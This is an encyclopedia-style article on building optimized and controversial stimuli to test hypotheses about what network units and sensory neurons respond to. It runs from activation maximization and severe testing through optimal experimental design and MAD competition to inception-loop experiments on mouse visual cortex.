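# Controversial and activation-optimized stimuli for testing what a network unit responds to

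## Tuning hypotheses and how a stimulus can refute one

Controversial and activation-optimized stimuli are inputs that researchers construct to test claims about what makes one small part of a neural network respond. The part may be a living neuron in an animal's visual cortex or a number computed inside an artificial network. It is easy to form such a claim by showing the network thousands of photographs, picking out those that drew the strongest responses and describing what they have in common. Checking the description is harder, because a wrong one can fit every photograph in the collection. Researchers therefore construct new inputs to find cases where the description fails.

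### Units and claims about them

A unit is a quantity inside a network that takes a single value, f(x), for each input x. An artificial network for images applies layers of arithmetic to the pixel values, and any intermediate number can serve as a unit. A channel, which is one small filter applied at every position of the image, can also be a unit if the researcher pools its responses into one number. A weighted sum of several neurons' responses, usually called a direction, qualifies too. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, use "feature" for any such scalar function of the input. For a living neuron, the response is typically a firing rate, which varies between showings of the same picture, so f(x) is an average over repeats.

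A unit's tuning function maps inputs to responses. It can't be plotted in full, because even a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image has 784 dimensions. Experimenters therefore vary one property, such as orientation, and hold the rest fixed. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel found a neuron in a cat's visual cortex that fired strongly for a bar of light, but only at certain positions and orientations. Olah and colleagues similarly rotated the images that excited an artificial unit that responds to curves. As the images turned, its response faded and the unit tuned to the next orientation responded more strongly.

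A tuning hypothesis is a guess at the whole function based on slices and samples of this kind. The loosest form is a verbal label, such as "responds to dog heads". A label is easy to state and remember, but it doesn't specify how strongly the unit should respond to a cartoon dog or an upside-down dog's head.

A parametric formula is far more exact. The standard example is the Gabor filter, a set of pixel weights in the shape of a striped patch that fades out toward its edges:

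w(u, v) = exp(−(u′² + γ²v′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu′/λ + φ)

Here u′ and v′ are the pixel coordinates after rotation by an angle θ. The predicted response is the weighted sum of the pixels, often with negative values set to zero. The angle, the stripe spacing λ, the phase φ and the size and shape of the patch (σ and γ) determine the prediction for every image, up to an overall scale. Later experiments on mouse visual cortex tested this formula.

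The last form is an encoding model, a function that predicts a unit's or neuron's response from the input, with parameters fitted to recordings. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes the usual method, which passes the image through a nonlinear stage, such as one layer of a trained network, and then fits a weighted sum of the outputs to each neuron's measured responses. There are often thousands of outputs, so the fit needs a penalty on large weights. The fitted model makes a definite prediction for any image, but it is very hard to summarize in a sentence.

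### Why prediction on natural inputs leaves rivals standing

Researchers usually test a hypothesis by using it to predict responses to inputs that played no part in forming it. These held-out inputs are nearly always natural, drawn from the distribution the network was trained on or the animal normally sees. Kriegeskorte and Douglas caution that a successful test supports a claim only about the population from which its inputs were drawn. Predicting responses to new photographs, for example, supports a claim about responses to photographs.

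Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cars in a middle layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They traced its response to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. Someone who had seen only its responses to photographs might propose a simpler hypothesis, that the unit responds to wheels. In photographs, car wheels mostly appear with windows above them, so the two hypotheses predict nearly the same responses.

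Suppose that, out of 10,000 photographs, 1,000 show cars and 20 show wheels with no windows (bicycles, carts), and that the unit responds with 1 to every car and 0 to everything else. The wheels hypothesis is then wrong about all 20 pictures that bear on the question, but its predictions still correlate with the unit's responses at 0.99.

The same question arises with real units. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows photographs that excite a unit beside images synthesized for it, with captions that give the alternatives as questions: baseballs or stripes, animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill warned more generally against accepting a hypothesis as probably true on the grounds that it accounts for all the known phenomena, since two conflicting hypotheses sometimes both do so tolerably well (quoted in the Stanford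 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

A second ambiguity looks similar, but no stimulus can resolve it. An encoding model predicts with a weighted sum of features, and a different set of features can give exactly the same sums. If F is the table of feature values for each image, w the weights and M any invertible matrix, then Fw = (FM)(M⁻¹w), so the remixed features FM give the same predictions with adjusted weights. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call it the "feature fallacy" to read a model's success as support for its particular features. They add that a penalty on the weights reduces the ambiguity without removing it. "Wheels" and "wheels below windows" don't have this problem, because they are different functions that agree on most photographs but differ on at least one possible image.

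### Activation maximization

One way to get away from the photographs is to build an input from the unit's own response. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and named it activation maximization. They noted that people who searched the training set for the most exciting examples were restricting themselves needlessly, and they posed the search as an optimization over all inputs of a fixed size:

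x* = argmax f(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

The size limit matters. For a unit that just takes a weighted sum of pixels, f(x) = w·x + b, multiplying a good input by ten makes it about ten times better, and without a limit there is no optimum at all. With the limit, the answer is x* = ρw/‖w‖, a scaled copy of the unit's own weights. For deeper units no such formula exists and the researcher has to climb:

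1. Fill the input with random pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient ∂f/∂x, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the response would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter.
3. Take a small step, x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η sets the step size, and rescale x to norm ρ.
4. Go back to step 2 until the response has all but stopped rising.

This procedure works like network training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, still use the same update, without the rescaling. Because the problem is non-convex, as both they and Erhan and colleagues point out, the ascent can end at a local maximum.

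Erhan and colleagues checked for this by running each search from nine random starts, on networks for handwritten digits and for small patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar peak responses. These networks were small by later standards, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. They also tried keeping the digit images within the range of real pixel values, but dropped the restriction because it gave worse results, so some of their optima were not possible digit images.

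The content of an optimized input is there because it raised the unit's response, but a single such image can still suggest the wrong description. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert discuss a unit whose first optimized image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that it responded to the tops of dog heads. They then optimized several images at once, with a term that pushed the images to differ. Some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward, which changed the description to something like fur texture. Photographs broadly supported this. A spoon in one of them excited the unit because its colour and grain were close enough to dog fur, which is strong evidence against "dog heads".

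A single optimal input can mislead researchers about what a unit responds to, even when the search works perfectly. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, borrow the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár's example of a unit that responds to images of random static. Its optimal input may be a plain grey square. If each of d pixels varies independently around grey with standard deviation σ, the most probable single image is uniform grey, yet almost every sample lies at a distance of about σ√d from it. A unit that tracks the probability of an image as static would therefore respond most strongly to uniform grey, which looks nothing like static.

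### What it takes for a hypothesis to fail

So an optimized image is better used to test a description than to come up with one. Karl Popper argued that a single contrary observation can refute a universal claim, but no number of agreeing observations can prove it. In his view, a statement that no observation could refute has no content about the world.

Leavitt and Morcos apply this standard to research on network units and find that much of it falls short. For example, nobody can say what would count against the hypothesis that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function. They revise this hypothesis in stages until it predicts that removing units selective for, say, curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to the units' selectivity. In the final version, they also include a rival hypothesis, that removing certain combinations of units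 would do more damage. Much of the improvement comes from making the hypothesis quantitative, because, they write, "an unquantifiable hypothesis risks being an unfalsifiable hypothesis".

A hypothesis can be refutable in principle and still pass a test that was unlikely to refute it. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, therefore asks how likely a given test was to catch the error. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) defines a test as severe if it would probably have produced evidence against the hypothesis were it false, and that probability is the test's severity. In the invented photograph example, a random sample of 100 has about an 82 percent chance of containing none of the 20 informative pictures, so even if a single misfit counts as failure, the severity against this particular error is only 18 percent. If passing instead requires a correlation of 0.9, the wheels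 hypothesis passes even on all 10,000 photographs, so the severity is zero, and one well-made picture of wheels without windows is a better test than the full set.

*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (Mayo, 2026) discusses the argument by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues that comparisons between networks and people seldom meet even a weak version of this requirement. In one experiment Mayo summarizes, people and networks learned categories of objects from labelled examples, and the arrangement of the parts determined the category. The network seemed to do as well as people until the experimenters swapped the positions of the parts. People then changed their answers, but the network did not.

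Bowers replied to her post with the case of Centaur, a language model adapted to simulate human behaviour in psychology experiments. On withheld data, Centaur predicted behaviour better than established cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. When Bowers and his colleagues changed the materials, it could often recall 256 digits in a memory task where people manage about seven. By his account, *Nature*, which had published the model, declined their critique partly on the ground that nobody should expect Centaur to replicate human behaviour in extreme situations. The disagreement he reports is about which inputs the model was supposed to cover. It arose after the model had failed, and it would have been better to settle it before the test.

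A tuning hypothesis therefore needs two additions before anyone runs the test. One is its set of admissible inputs, A: those it claims to cover and on which it may fairly be tested. The other is a tolerance ε, the largest error that its proponent will accept. With h(x) for the predicted response, the claim becomes

|h(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in A

and a single admissible input with a larger error refutes it. A claim about average error over photographs is different, and no single image can refute that. For living neurons the tolerance has to allow for noise; Kriegeskorte and Douglas call the best accuracy that the noise permits the noise ceiling. An artificial unit normally gives the same number each time, so there the tolerance covers only the looseness of the hypothesis itself.

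Choosing A, the set of allowed stimuli, causes most of the difficulty. If A contains only ordinary photographs, the wheels hypothesis is nearly safe from refutation but covers very little. If A contains every array of pixels, a verbal label will probably fail on some pattern of noise that its proponent never had in mind. Critics who object that optimized inputs are unnatural are in effect arguing for a smaller A. Either choice is defensible if it is made before testing. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* observes that research on synthesized images has no culture of pre-registration, and that researchers adjust objectives and settings by hand until they are satisfied with the pictures.

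Even then, a failed prediction may be due to a background assumption rather than the hypothesis. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that experiments only test hypotheses in groups, together with assumptions about instruments and circumstances, so a failure shows that something in the group is wrong but not which part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics, rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, but it does not exist.

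A test of a unit relies on mundane auxiliary assumptions. If the car unit does not respond to a bicycle, wheels alone may not be enough to activate it, but the spoked wheels may also be the wrong kind, they may have fallen outside the unit's field of view, or the software may have scaled the pixels differently than in training. A better stimulus is a photograph of a car with the windows painted out, compared with a control that has a patch of the same size painted elsewhere. This test still relies on assumptions, as Duhem would correctly point out, but there are fewer of them and each can be checked separately.

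### Checking the optimum and checking the disagreement

Constructed inputs can test a hypothesis in two ways. In the first, the researcher runs activation maximization within A to obtain x* and checks whether the hypothesis predicted a response that high. In the second, the researcher builds the input that maximizes h and measures whether the unit responds to it about as strongly as to x*. The first test can refute a hypothesis even if x* is only a local peak. If x* excites the unit strongly and h(x*) is low, the hypothesis has failed at x*, whether or not a better input exists. A pass is less conclusive, because a weak search may have missed an input that would refute the hypothesis.

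The second way needs at least two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, and looks for the admissible input on which their predictions lie furthest apart:

x_d = argmax |h₁(x) − h₂(x)|, over all x in A

A disagreement search looks for controversial stimuli, which are inputs on which rival hypotheses make clearly different predictions. Statisticians have had formal criteria for choosing such inputs since the 1960s. If two hypotheses predict responses h₁ and h₂ and the unit's actual response is f, the errors |h₁ − f| and |h₂ − f| must add up to at least |h₁ − h₂|. So if the predictions differ by more than 2ε, at least one hypothesis is off by more than the tolerance ε, however the unit responds.

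Neither test can replace the other. Suppose that on one account, the car unit averages the evidence for wheels and for windows, and on a rival account, it requires both. Both accounts predict a full response to a complete car, so the optimal stimulus cannot distinguish them. A picture of wheels alone can, because the first account predicts half the full response and the second predicts none.

A disagreement search can only distinguish between the hypotheses it is given. InceptionV1 also contains a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If the two hypotheses were "cat eyes" and "cat whiskers", the search would produce unusual images of cats and give no reason to test a car. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found the response to cars by optimizing a varied set of images to activate the unit.

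## Choosing stimuli to separate rival models, 1965 to 2013

The practice of searching for stimuli on which models disagree comes from statistics. Experimenters had several possible mechanisms for a process, each with its own equation, and wanted to find the right one in as few runs as possible. The equivalent of a stimulus was a setting of the apparatus, such as a temperature or a dose. In *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, Box and Hill (1967) distinguished this problem from the more familiar one of estimating a process's output over a range of settings, which can be done without finding the right equation.

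### Measuring where the predictions differ most

In 1965 Hunter and Reiner proposed a rule for two rival equations, which Wiens (2009) restates in *Robust discrimination designs*. The experimenter fits both equations to the data collected so far and takes the next measurement at

x_next = argmax [h₁(x, θ̂₁) − h₂(x, θ̂₂)]²

Here h₁ and h₂ are the two predictions, and θ̂₁ and θ̂₂ are the current best estimates of their parameters. After the new measurement, the experimenter refits both equations and searches again.

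The squared gap also determines how many trials the experimenter needs. If both hypotheses are fully specified and the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² everywhere, the probability that the best available test will detect that hypothesis 2 is true rather than hypothesis 1 is

power = Φ(√(n·g/σ²) − z)

This formula follows from a theorem in Wiens. In it, n is the number of trials, g is the squared gap averaged over the stimuli shown, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z sets the false-alarm rate (1.645 for 5 percent). Since n and g appear only as a product, doubling g halves the number of trials needed.

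Suppose that two image features, a and b, each have mean 0 and variance 1 over natural inputs, with a correlation of 0.95. They could be the amount of wheel and the amount of window in a photograph. Hypothesis 1 says that a unit's response equals a, and hypothesis 2 says that it equals b. If hypothesis 1 is true, hypothesis 2 still explains about 90 percent of the variance on natural inputs, because 0.95² is 0.9025. The mean squared gap between the predictions is

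E[(a − b)²] = 1 + 1 − 2(0.95) = 2(1 − 0.95) = 0.1

A stimulus designed to have a = 2 and b = −2 gives a gap of 4 and a squared gap of 16. With equal noise, the experimenter therefore needs about 1/160 as many trials as with randomly chosen natural inputs. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 4, reaching 80 percent power takes 990 trials with the natural inputs and 7 with the designed stimulus.

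The reduction in trials depends on whether such a stimulus exists and is admissible. Over natural inputs, the difference a − b has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so a difference of 4 is more than twelve standard deviations out. If the features are roughly normal, no collection of photographs will contain such a stimulus. The experimenter has to build it, which may be impossible if a and b depend on mostly the same pixels. Photographs can still provide a smaller difference. About one in 640 would have a and b at least 1 apart, and showing only those would cut the number of trials at least tenfold.

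### Letting the rival fit as well as it can

Neither hypothesis in this example has a free parameter, which is unusual. If hypothesis 2 were only that the response is proportional to b, with an unknown constant c, the constructed stimulus could not separate the two hypotheses on its own. With c = −1, hypothesis 2 would predict a response of 2 at b = −2, the same as hypothesis 1.

Atkinson and Fedorov dealt with this in 1975 with a criterion that they called T-optimality. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, give it in a form that, for a finite list of stimuli, becomes

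ξ* = argmax over ξ of { min over θ₂ of Σᵢ ξᵢ [h₁(xᵢ) − h₂(xᵢ, θ₂)]² }

A design ξ lists the stimuli x₁, x₂, … and the fraction of trials ξᵢ given to each. Model 1 is treated as true, with its parameters fixed. For each design, the inner minimum finds the parameters θ₂ that bring model 2 as close as possible to model 1 on those stimuli. The outer maximum then picks the design for which the remaining gap is largest. This gap can't be due to a poor choice of θ₂.

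In the example, the criterion favours a different stimulus, a = 2 and b = 0. Hypothesis 2 then predicts 0 whatever the value of c, so the squared gap is always 4. If neither feature can go beyond ±2, no design does better, because setting c = 0 in hypothesis 2 always leaves a squared gap of at most 4. On natural inputs the best c is 0.95, which leaves a mean squared gap of 0.0975. The made stimulus now has an advantage of a factor of about 41, which is still large but well below 160.

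Dette and colleagues simulated a test to distinguish a straight line from a cubic curve on the interval from −1 to 1. One design spread 48 observations evenly over −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The T-optimal design used −1, −1/2, 1/2 and 1, with 8 observations at each end and 16 at each inner point. The line closest to x³ is 3x/4, and it differs from x³ the most at these four points, by 1/4. With a cubic coefficient of 2 and noise of variance 1, the test detected the curve in 89.6 percent of simulations using the T-optimal design and 63.8 percent using the even design. With a coefficient of 0.5, the rates were 10.4 and 9.2 percent, so the better design helped little when the models barely differed. In Mayo's terms, the better design makes the test of the straight line more severe with the same number of observations.

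The criterion is asymmetric, as Harman and Müller (2017) point out in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination*. It requires the experimenter to assume that one of the models is true, even though the experiment is meant to find out which one is. A design that works well if model 1 is true may not work well if model 2 is.

### Entropy and more than two hypotheses

Box and Hill took a different route, which treats the rivals alike and works for any number of them. The experimenter assigns each hypothesis i a probability πᵢ, and measures the overall uncertainty by the entropy

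H(π) = −Σᵢ πᵢ log₂ πᵢ

This is zero when one hypothesis is certain and largest when all are equally probable. Before showing a stimulus x, the experimenter considers every response y that might follow, works out how each would change the probabilities, and averages the entropy that would remain. The stimulus to choose is

x_next = argmax { H(π) − Σ_y p(y | x) H(π | y, x) }

where p(y | x) is the probability of response y, averaged over the hypotheses with weights πᵢ, and H(π | y, x) is the entropy after observing y. The 1967 procedure actually used an upper bound on this quantity, which was easier to compute. Vatcheva (2000) describes the criterion as a measure of the information that each experiment provides.

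If two hypotheses about a neuron are equally probable, the entropy is 1 bit. Each trial shows whether the neuron fires or stays silent. If a stimulus has a 90 percent chance of making it fire under one hypothesis and a 10 percent chance under the other, a single trial leaves the experimenter 90 percent sure of one of them, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the chances are 60 and 40 percent, the entropy falls only to 0.97 bits, so the first stimulus is about 18 times as informative.

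The entropy criterion also allows for noise that changes with the response. This suits neurons, whose firing usually varies more from trial to trial at higher rates. Predictions of 2 and 7 spikes are then easier to tell apart than predictions of 50 and 55, though the squared gap is 25 in both cases. But the experimenter has to supply starting probabilities and a full description of the noise.

### Searching with a living neuron

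Sensory neuroscientists began by searching for strong responses instead of disagreements. In 1974 Harth and Tzanakou introduced Alopex, short for "algorithm of pattern extraction", and applied it to neurons in the frog's visual system. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, explain that it climbs towards a stronger response without knowing the gradient. The experimenter changes every pixel at random, records whether firing rises or falls, and uses the correlation to choose the next pattern. In its simplest form the update for pixel i is

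xᵢ ← xᵢ + γ·Δxᵢ·Δr + random change

where Δxᵢ is the last change in that pixel, Δr is the change in firing that came with it, and γ sets the step size. A pixel that became brighter as firing rose becomes brighter again, and one that became brighter as firing fell becomes darker.

This is activation maximization with an estimated gradient. The estimate takes many presentations because all the pixels change together, which mixes each pixel's effect with the effects of the others. For a 32 by 32 image, it takes around a thousand presentations before the estimate for a typical pixel is as large as its error, even if the neuron is perfectly reliable. Erhan and colleagues worked with artificial units, so they could compute the exact gradient at every step.

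Later experimenters used related methods on the primary visual and auditory cortices. According to DiMattina and Zhang, these experiments recovered known properties, such as tuning to orientation. Recovering known properties is a useful check on the search, but it doesn't separate rival accounts of how a neuron combines its inputs, just as an image of a complete car didn't separate the two accounts of the car unit.

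One way rival models can be separated is by finding different stimuli that all produce the same response. If a neuron in the ear adds the amplitudes of two tones, A₁ and A₂, the pairs that give equal firing lie on a straight line, such as A₁ + A₂ = constant. If it adds their energies, which are proportional to the squared amplitudes, the pairs lie on an ellipse. Gollisch and colleagues found ellipses for auditory receptors in locusts, which supported the energy account. In a review of such experiments, Benda et al. (2007) list better data for telling hypotheses apart as one of the main benefits of choosing stimuli during the recording.

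### Stimuli for estimating and stimuli for comparing

Hunter and Reiner's rule uses fitted parameters, so a bad fit can send the experimenter to the wrong stimulus. DiMattina and Zhang show how easily this happens. Take a small network whose response is r = v·g(wx), where w and v are weights and g is a curved function. If the stimuli cover only a narrow range, g may look like a power function, g(u) ≈ A·u^α, and then

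r ≈ A·v·w^α·x^α

Only the product v·w^α affects the response, so a large v with a small w fits as well as a small v with a large w. In their simulation, stimuli between −0.5 and 0.5 left the estimates scattered along a curve of equally good fits, while stimuli between −2 and 2 brought them close to the true values. Better stimuli remove this ambiguity, unlike the one caused by the remixed features that Kriegeskorte and Douglas discuss.

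They therefore recommend that the experimenter first pick stimuli to estimate each model's parameters precisely, one model at a time, and then pick stimuli on which the fitted models disagree. For two models and Gaussian noise, their likelihood criterion reduces to maximizing [h₁(x, θ₁) − h₂(x, θ₂)]², as Hunter and Reiner had proposed.

In their 2011 study, DiMattina and Zhang tested the procedure on a simulated neuron that added the outputs of two subunits, each of which applied a Gabor filter to a 12 by 12 pixel patch. The rival model multiplied the outputs. After the first stage, the correct model came out ahead only about half the time on a standard score that balances fit against the number of parameters. Adding 500 stimuli optimized for comparing the models raised this to 24 runs out of 25. Adding stimuli optimized for estimating parameters instead helped moderately. Adding random stimuli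 did not help, probably because a random pattern of 144 pixels seldom resembles either Gabor patch, so it rarely drives both subunits hard enough to show whether their outputs are added or multiplied.

This striking result comes from a simulation in which one of the two candidate models was exactly right. Researchers later used the same procedure in recordings from the primate auditory midbrain to choose between two models of how neurons process sound frequencies. DiMattina and Zhang note that very few studies of single neurons in living animals had compared models this way during the recording. Most researchers compared models afterwards, when they could no longer present the stimulus that would have distinguished them.

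### Maximum differentiation competition

Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, applied the idea to whole images, with people in place of neurons. They compared models that predict a perceived quantity such as contrast or image quality. The experimenter holds one model's output fixed while changing the image to push the other's as high and then as low as possible. If people can easily see a difference in that quantity between the two resulting images, the fixed model is wrong, because it scored them as equal. The experimenter then swaps the models' roles.

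Their introductory example uses a bright square of luminance L₂ on a darker background of luminance L₁. Perceived contrast is the difference L₂ − L₁ in one model and the ratio (L₂ − L₁)/L₁ in the other. Suppose the display can show luminances from 10 to 100 and the search starts at L₁ = 20 and L₂ = 40. If the difference is held at 20, the pairs (L₁, L₂) with the highest and lowest ratios are (10, 30) and (80, 100), with ratios of 2 and 0.25. If the ratio is held at 1, the pairs with the largest and smallest differences are (50, 100) and (10, 20), with differences of 50 and 10. An observer who sees much more contrast in (10, 30) than in (80, 100) would refute the difference model.

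For photographs no such formula is available, and the experimenter has to move through the space of images in small steps. At the current image Y, let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two models' outputs with respect to the pixels. To raise model 2 without changing model 1:

1. Remove from g₂ the part that points along g₁, which leaves g = g₂ − [(g₂·g₁)/(g₁·g₁)] g₁.
2. Take a small step, Y′ = Y + λg.
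3. Add a small multiple of model 1's gradient at Y′, just enough to return model 1's output to its starting value.
4. Repeat until the image stops changing appreciably.

With two pixels, g₁ = (1, 1) and g₂ = (3, 1) give g = (1, −1). Adding λg to the image, for a small λ, leaves model 1's output unchanged, since 1 − 1 = 0, and raises model 2's output by 2λ, since 3 − 1 = 2. To lower model 2's output, the experimenter subtracts λg instead. The third step is necessary because images with the same model 1 output usually lie on a curved surface, and moving in a straight line leaves that surface slightly.

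Wang and Simoncelli compared two measures of how much a distorted image differs from the original. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the mean, variance and covariance of the pixels in small windows and reaches 1 only if the images are identical. Both did well on ordinary distortions such as compression and blur. Slides by Wang and Simoncelli (2005) report that, over 779 images in seven sets, correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 for MSE and from 0.94 to 0.99 for SSIM. MSE did slightly better than SSIM on added noise.

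The synthesized images separated the measures much more clearly. All images with the same MSE lie on a sphere around the original. The search moved around this sphere from a noisy photograph with a typical pixel error of 32 on a 0 to 255 scale, and found one image of very high quality and another in which important structures were barely recognizable. The search also exposed a failure of SSIM. Two images with the same SSIM both had obvious flaws, but in one the damage was concentrated in small areas, where it looked worse.

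In the main experiment, five people compared 200 such pairs, made from 10 photographs at 10 levels of distortion, and judged each pair twice. At low levels, nobody could tell which image was better in either kind of pair. At medium and high levels, people picked the better image much more consistently in pairs with equal MSE than in pairs with equal SSIM, so SSIM matched their judgments better than MSE did. Both authors had helped to develop SSIM, and one was among the five observers, but the procedure treated the two measures alike.

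SSIM's advantage is less clear at high distortion than the average suggests, because observers disagreed strongly about the pairs with equal SSIM. If half of them firmly prefer one image and half the other, the average is 50 percent, the same as if nobody saw a difference. Wang and Simoncelli report this disagreement, which appears as large error bars. They also warn that the search can stop at a local optimum, so here too passing the test is weaker evidence for a model than failing is against it.

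They also recognized that the images may be highly unnatural, which might lead a researcher to restrict the range of images a model is meant to cover. In a later version, *Group MAD Competition*, Ma et al. avoided this problem by selecting images instead of synthesizing them, and compared 16 quality measures on 94,880 distorted photographs. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) extended selection to image classifiers. The controversiality score, developed around the same time, turned disagreement between classifiers into a quantity to optimize.

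### Few trials and weak models

Wang and Simoncelli suggested that their method could also work with recordings from single cells, but neurons are harder to test than people comparing two pictures. Suppose two models predict 10 and 12 spikes for the best stimulus available, and the variance of the count is about equal to its mean, as is common. By the power formula, separating them with 80 percent power takes about 17 repeats, after the experimenter has found the stimulus and fitted both models. Neurons also respond less when they repeatedly see similar stimuli, and a search shows them increasingly similar stimuli as it nears an optimum. DiMattina and Zhang mention mixing in random stimuli to counter this, though this requires even more trials. The responses of units in artificial networks are not noisy and do not weaken with repetition.

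Because trials were scarce, most of the experiments used simple stimuli. The studies that traced equal responses varied only two or three quantities at a time. *Active Learning of Neural Response Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Park et al., 2011) used data from colour-tuned neurons in macaque visual cortex and worked in a three-dimensional colour space. An experimenter can cover a space that small fairly well without a special rule for choosing stimuli. Searching for stimuli on which models disagree helps more as the number of dimensions grows, but fitting those models also takes more trials.

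A more serious limitation was that all the classical criteria assume one of the rival models has the correct form. Wiens calculated what happens if both are only approximately right, using two similar curves that rise from zero and level off. When he treated both curves as exact, the best design put all 20 observations at the single setting where the curves differed most, which gave a power of 73 percent at low noise. When he allowed small departures from both curves, the best design spread the observations over ten settings, and its worst-case power was 54 percent. Concentrating on the point of greatest disagreement is therefore risky when the models are rough, because the disagreement there may come from a formula error unrelated to the mechanism in question.

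According to DiMattina and Zhang, the linear and quadratic models of sensory neurons available in 2013 were practical to fit but inaccurate, while more realistic networks with several layers often had too many parameters to estimate from the recordings. An experimenter could calculate the stimulus on which two simple models disagreed most and still find that neither model predicted the neuron's response.

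## Images made to drive neurons, 2018 to 2026

By 2018, deep convolutional networks predicted the responses of cortical neurons better than the linear and quadratic models had. Such a network passes an image through several layers of small filters, with a nonlinear step after each layer. If the network predicts well enough, an experimenter can search for a stimulus on a computer and use the limited time with the animal to check the result.

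### The closed loop

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, describe a procedure that runs from the animal to a model and back:

1. Show an awake mouse 5,000 different photographs once each, and another 100 photographs ten times each, while a microscope records the activity of more than 2,000 neurons in its primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input.
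2. Overnight, train a network to predict each neuron's response to each photograph.
3. For each chosen neuron, run activation maximization on the network, starting from random static.
4. On the following days, find the same neurons again and show the mouse the synthesized images along with control images.
5. Compare the measured responses with the predictions.

With half a second per photograph and a short pause after each, the first step takes about an hour and a half. The fitted network is an encoding model, and neuroscientists call it a digital twin when they run simulated experiments on it in place of the neurons. Its prediction for neuron i has the form

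r̂ᵢ(x) = s(wᵢ · φ(x, pᵢ) + bᵢ)

Here φ(x, p) is the list of features the network computes at position p of image x. Each neuron has its own position pᵢ, weights wᵢ and offset bᵢ, and the function s keeps the prediction positive. Training minimizes the average of r̂ − r log r̂, which for any measured response r is smallest when r̂ = r. The model also corrects for eye movements, running and pupil size, which track changes in the responses unrelated to the image.

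All the neurons share the features φ. Walker and colleagues trained the network on 4,477 of the photographs and used the rest to tune the procedure. With 2,000 neurons, this gave about nine million responses for fitting φ, and each neuron's own data only had to determine its position, weights and offset. Sharing φ eased the shortage of data that had held back realistic models in 2013. On new photographs, the network reached 78 percent of the highest accuracy possible given the noise.

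The third step produces an image called the neuron's most exciting input, or MEI. Computing the gradient requires no stimulus presentations. Walker and colleagues averaged the gradient over four networks trained from different random starts and blurred the image after each gradient step, because fine-grained noise otherwise obscured the pattern.

### A test of the Gabor hypothesis

The common view of V1 was that Gabor patterns, the striped patches from the formula given earlier, are the best stimuli for its neurons. Two standard models imply this. If a neuron takes a weighted sum of the pixels with Gabor weights g₁, the best image of a given contrast is g₁ itself. The energy model uses two Gabor filters, g₁ and g₂, whose stripes lie a quarter of a cycle apart, and adds their squared outputs:

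E(x) = (g₁·x)² + (g₂·x)²

Suppose that both filters have length G and are orthogonal. Among images of norm ρ, E then reaches its maximum, ρ²G², at every image of the form

x = (ρ/G)(cos t · g₁ + sin t · g₂)

Each of these images is also a Gabor pattern, with its stripes shifted by the angle t. So under either model, no image of equal contrast should drive the neuron harder than its best Gabor.

The MEIs looked quite different. Many had sharp corners, checkerboards, dotted textures or curved strokes. The images alone didn't show what mouse neurons respond to, because they came from a network, and networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data. Walker and colleagues therefore tested the MEIs on the same neurons, after giving all the stimuli the same mean brightness and the same contrast (the standard deviation of the pixel values). Otherwise, an MEI could have produced a stronger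 response just because it was brighter or had higher contrast.

For the main comparison, they searched a fine grid of Gabor patterns for the one predicted to drive each neuron most strongly. In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to their MEI than to this best Gabor. The difference was significant in 93 of those neurons, while only 2 neurons responded significantly more to the Gabor. If there were no real differences, a 5 percent threshold would produce about four false positives in each direction.

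Walker and colleagues also used the network to select the Gabors, so if it predicted the wrong best Gabor for a neuron, the control was too weak. A second comparison avoids this problem. They refitted the network after removing the nonlinear steps from its shared layers to estimate each neuron's linear receptive field, the pattern of pixel weights that best predicts its responses. Across five mice, 569 of 750 neurons responded more to the MEI than to this pattern, 228 of them significantly. Ten responded significantly more to the linear pattern, fewer than the roughly 19 expected by chance.

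For each neuron, Walker and colleagues searched 5,000 new photographs for the patch with the highest predicted response, matching the patches to the MEI in size, position and contrast. The MEI drove a stronger response than the best natural patch in 114 of 150 neurons, significantly so in 52. The natural patch drove a significantly stronger response in 11 neurons, compared with the four expected by chance, so the network was probably wrong about the best image for a few neurons. The best patches looked strikingly like the MEIs, which shows that the MEIs' odd corners and textures do occur in natural scenes. Such patches are rare. On average, only 0.04 percent of patches, or two in 5,000, had a predicted response above three quarters of the response to the MEI.

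Walker and colleagues started with neurons that responded reliably and that both versions of the network predicted fairly well, then took the 150 for which the nonlinear version had the largest advantage. The Gabor hypothesis was most likely to fail on these neurons. The 131 that broke the Gabor rule refute it as a general claim about mouse V1, but they don't show what share of all V1 neurons break it.

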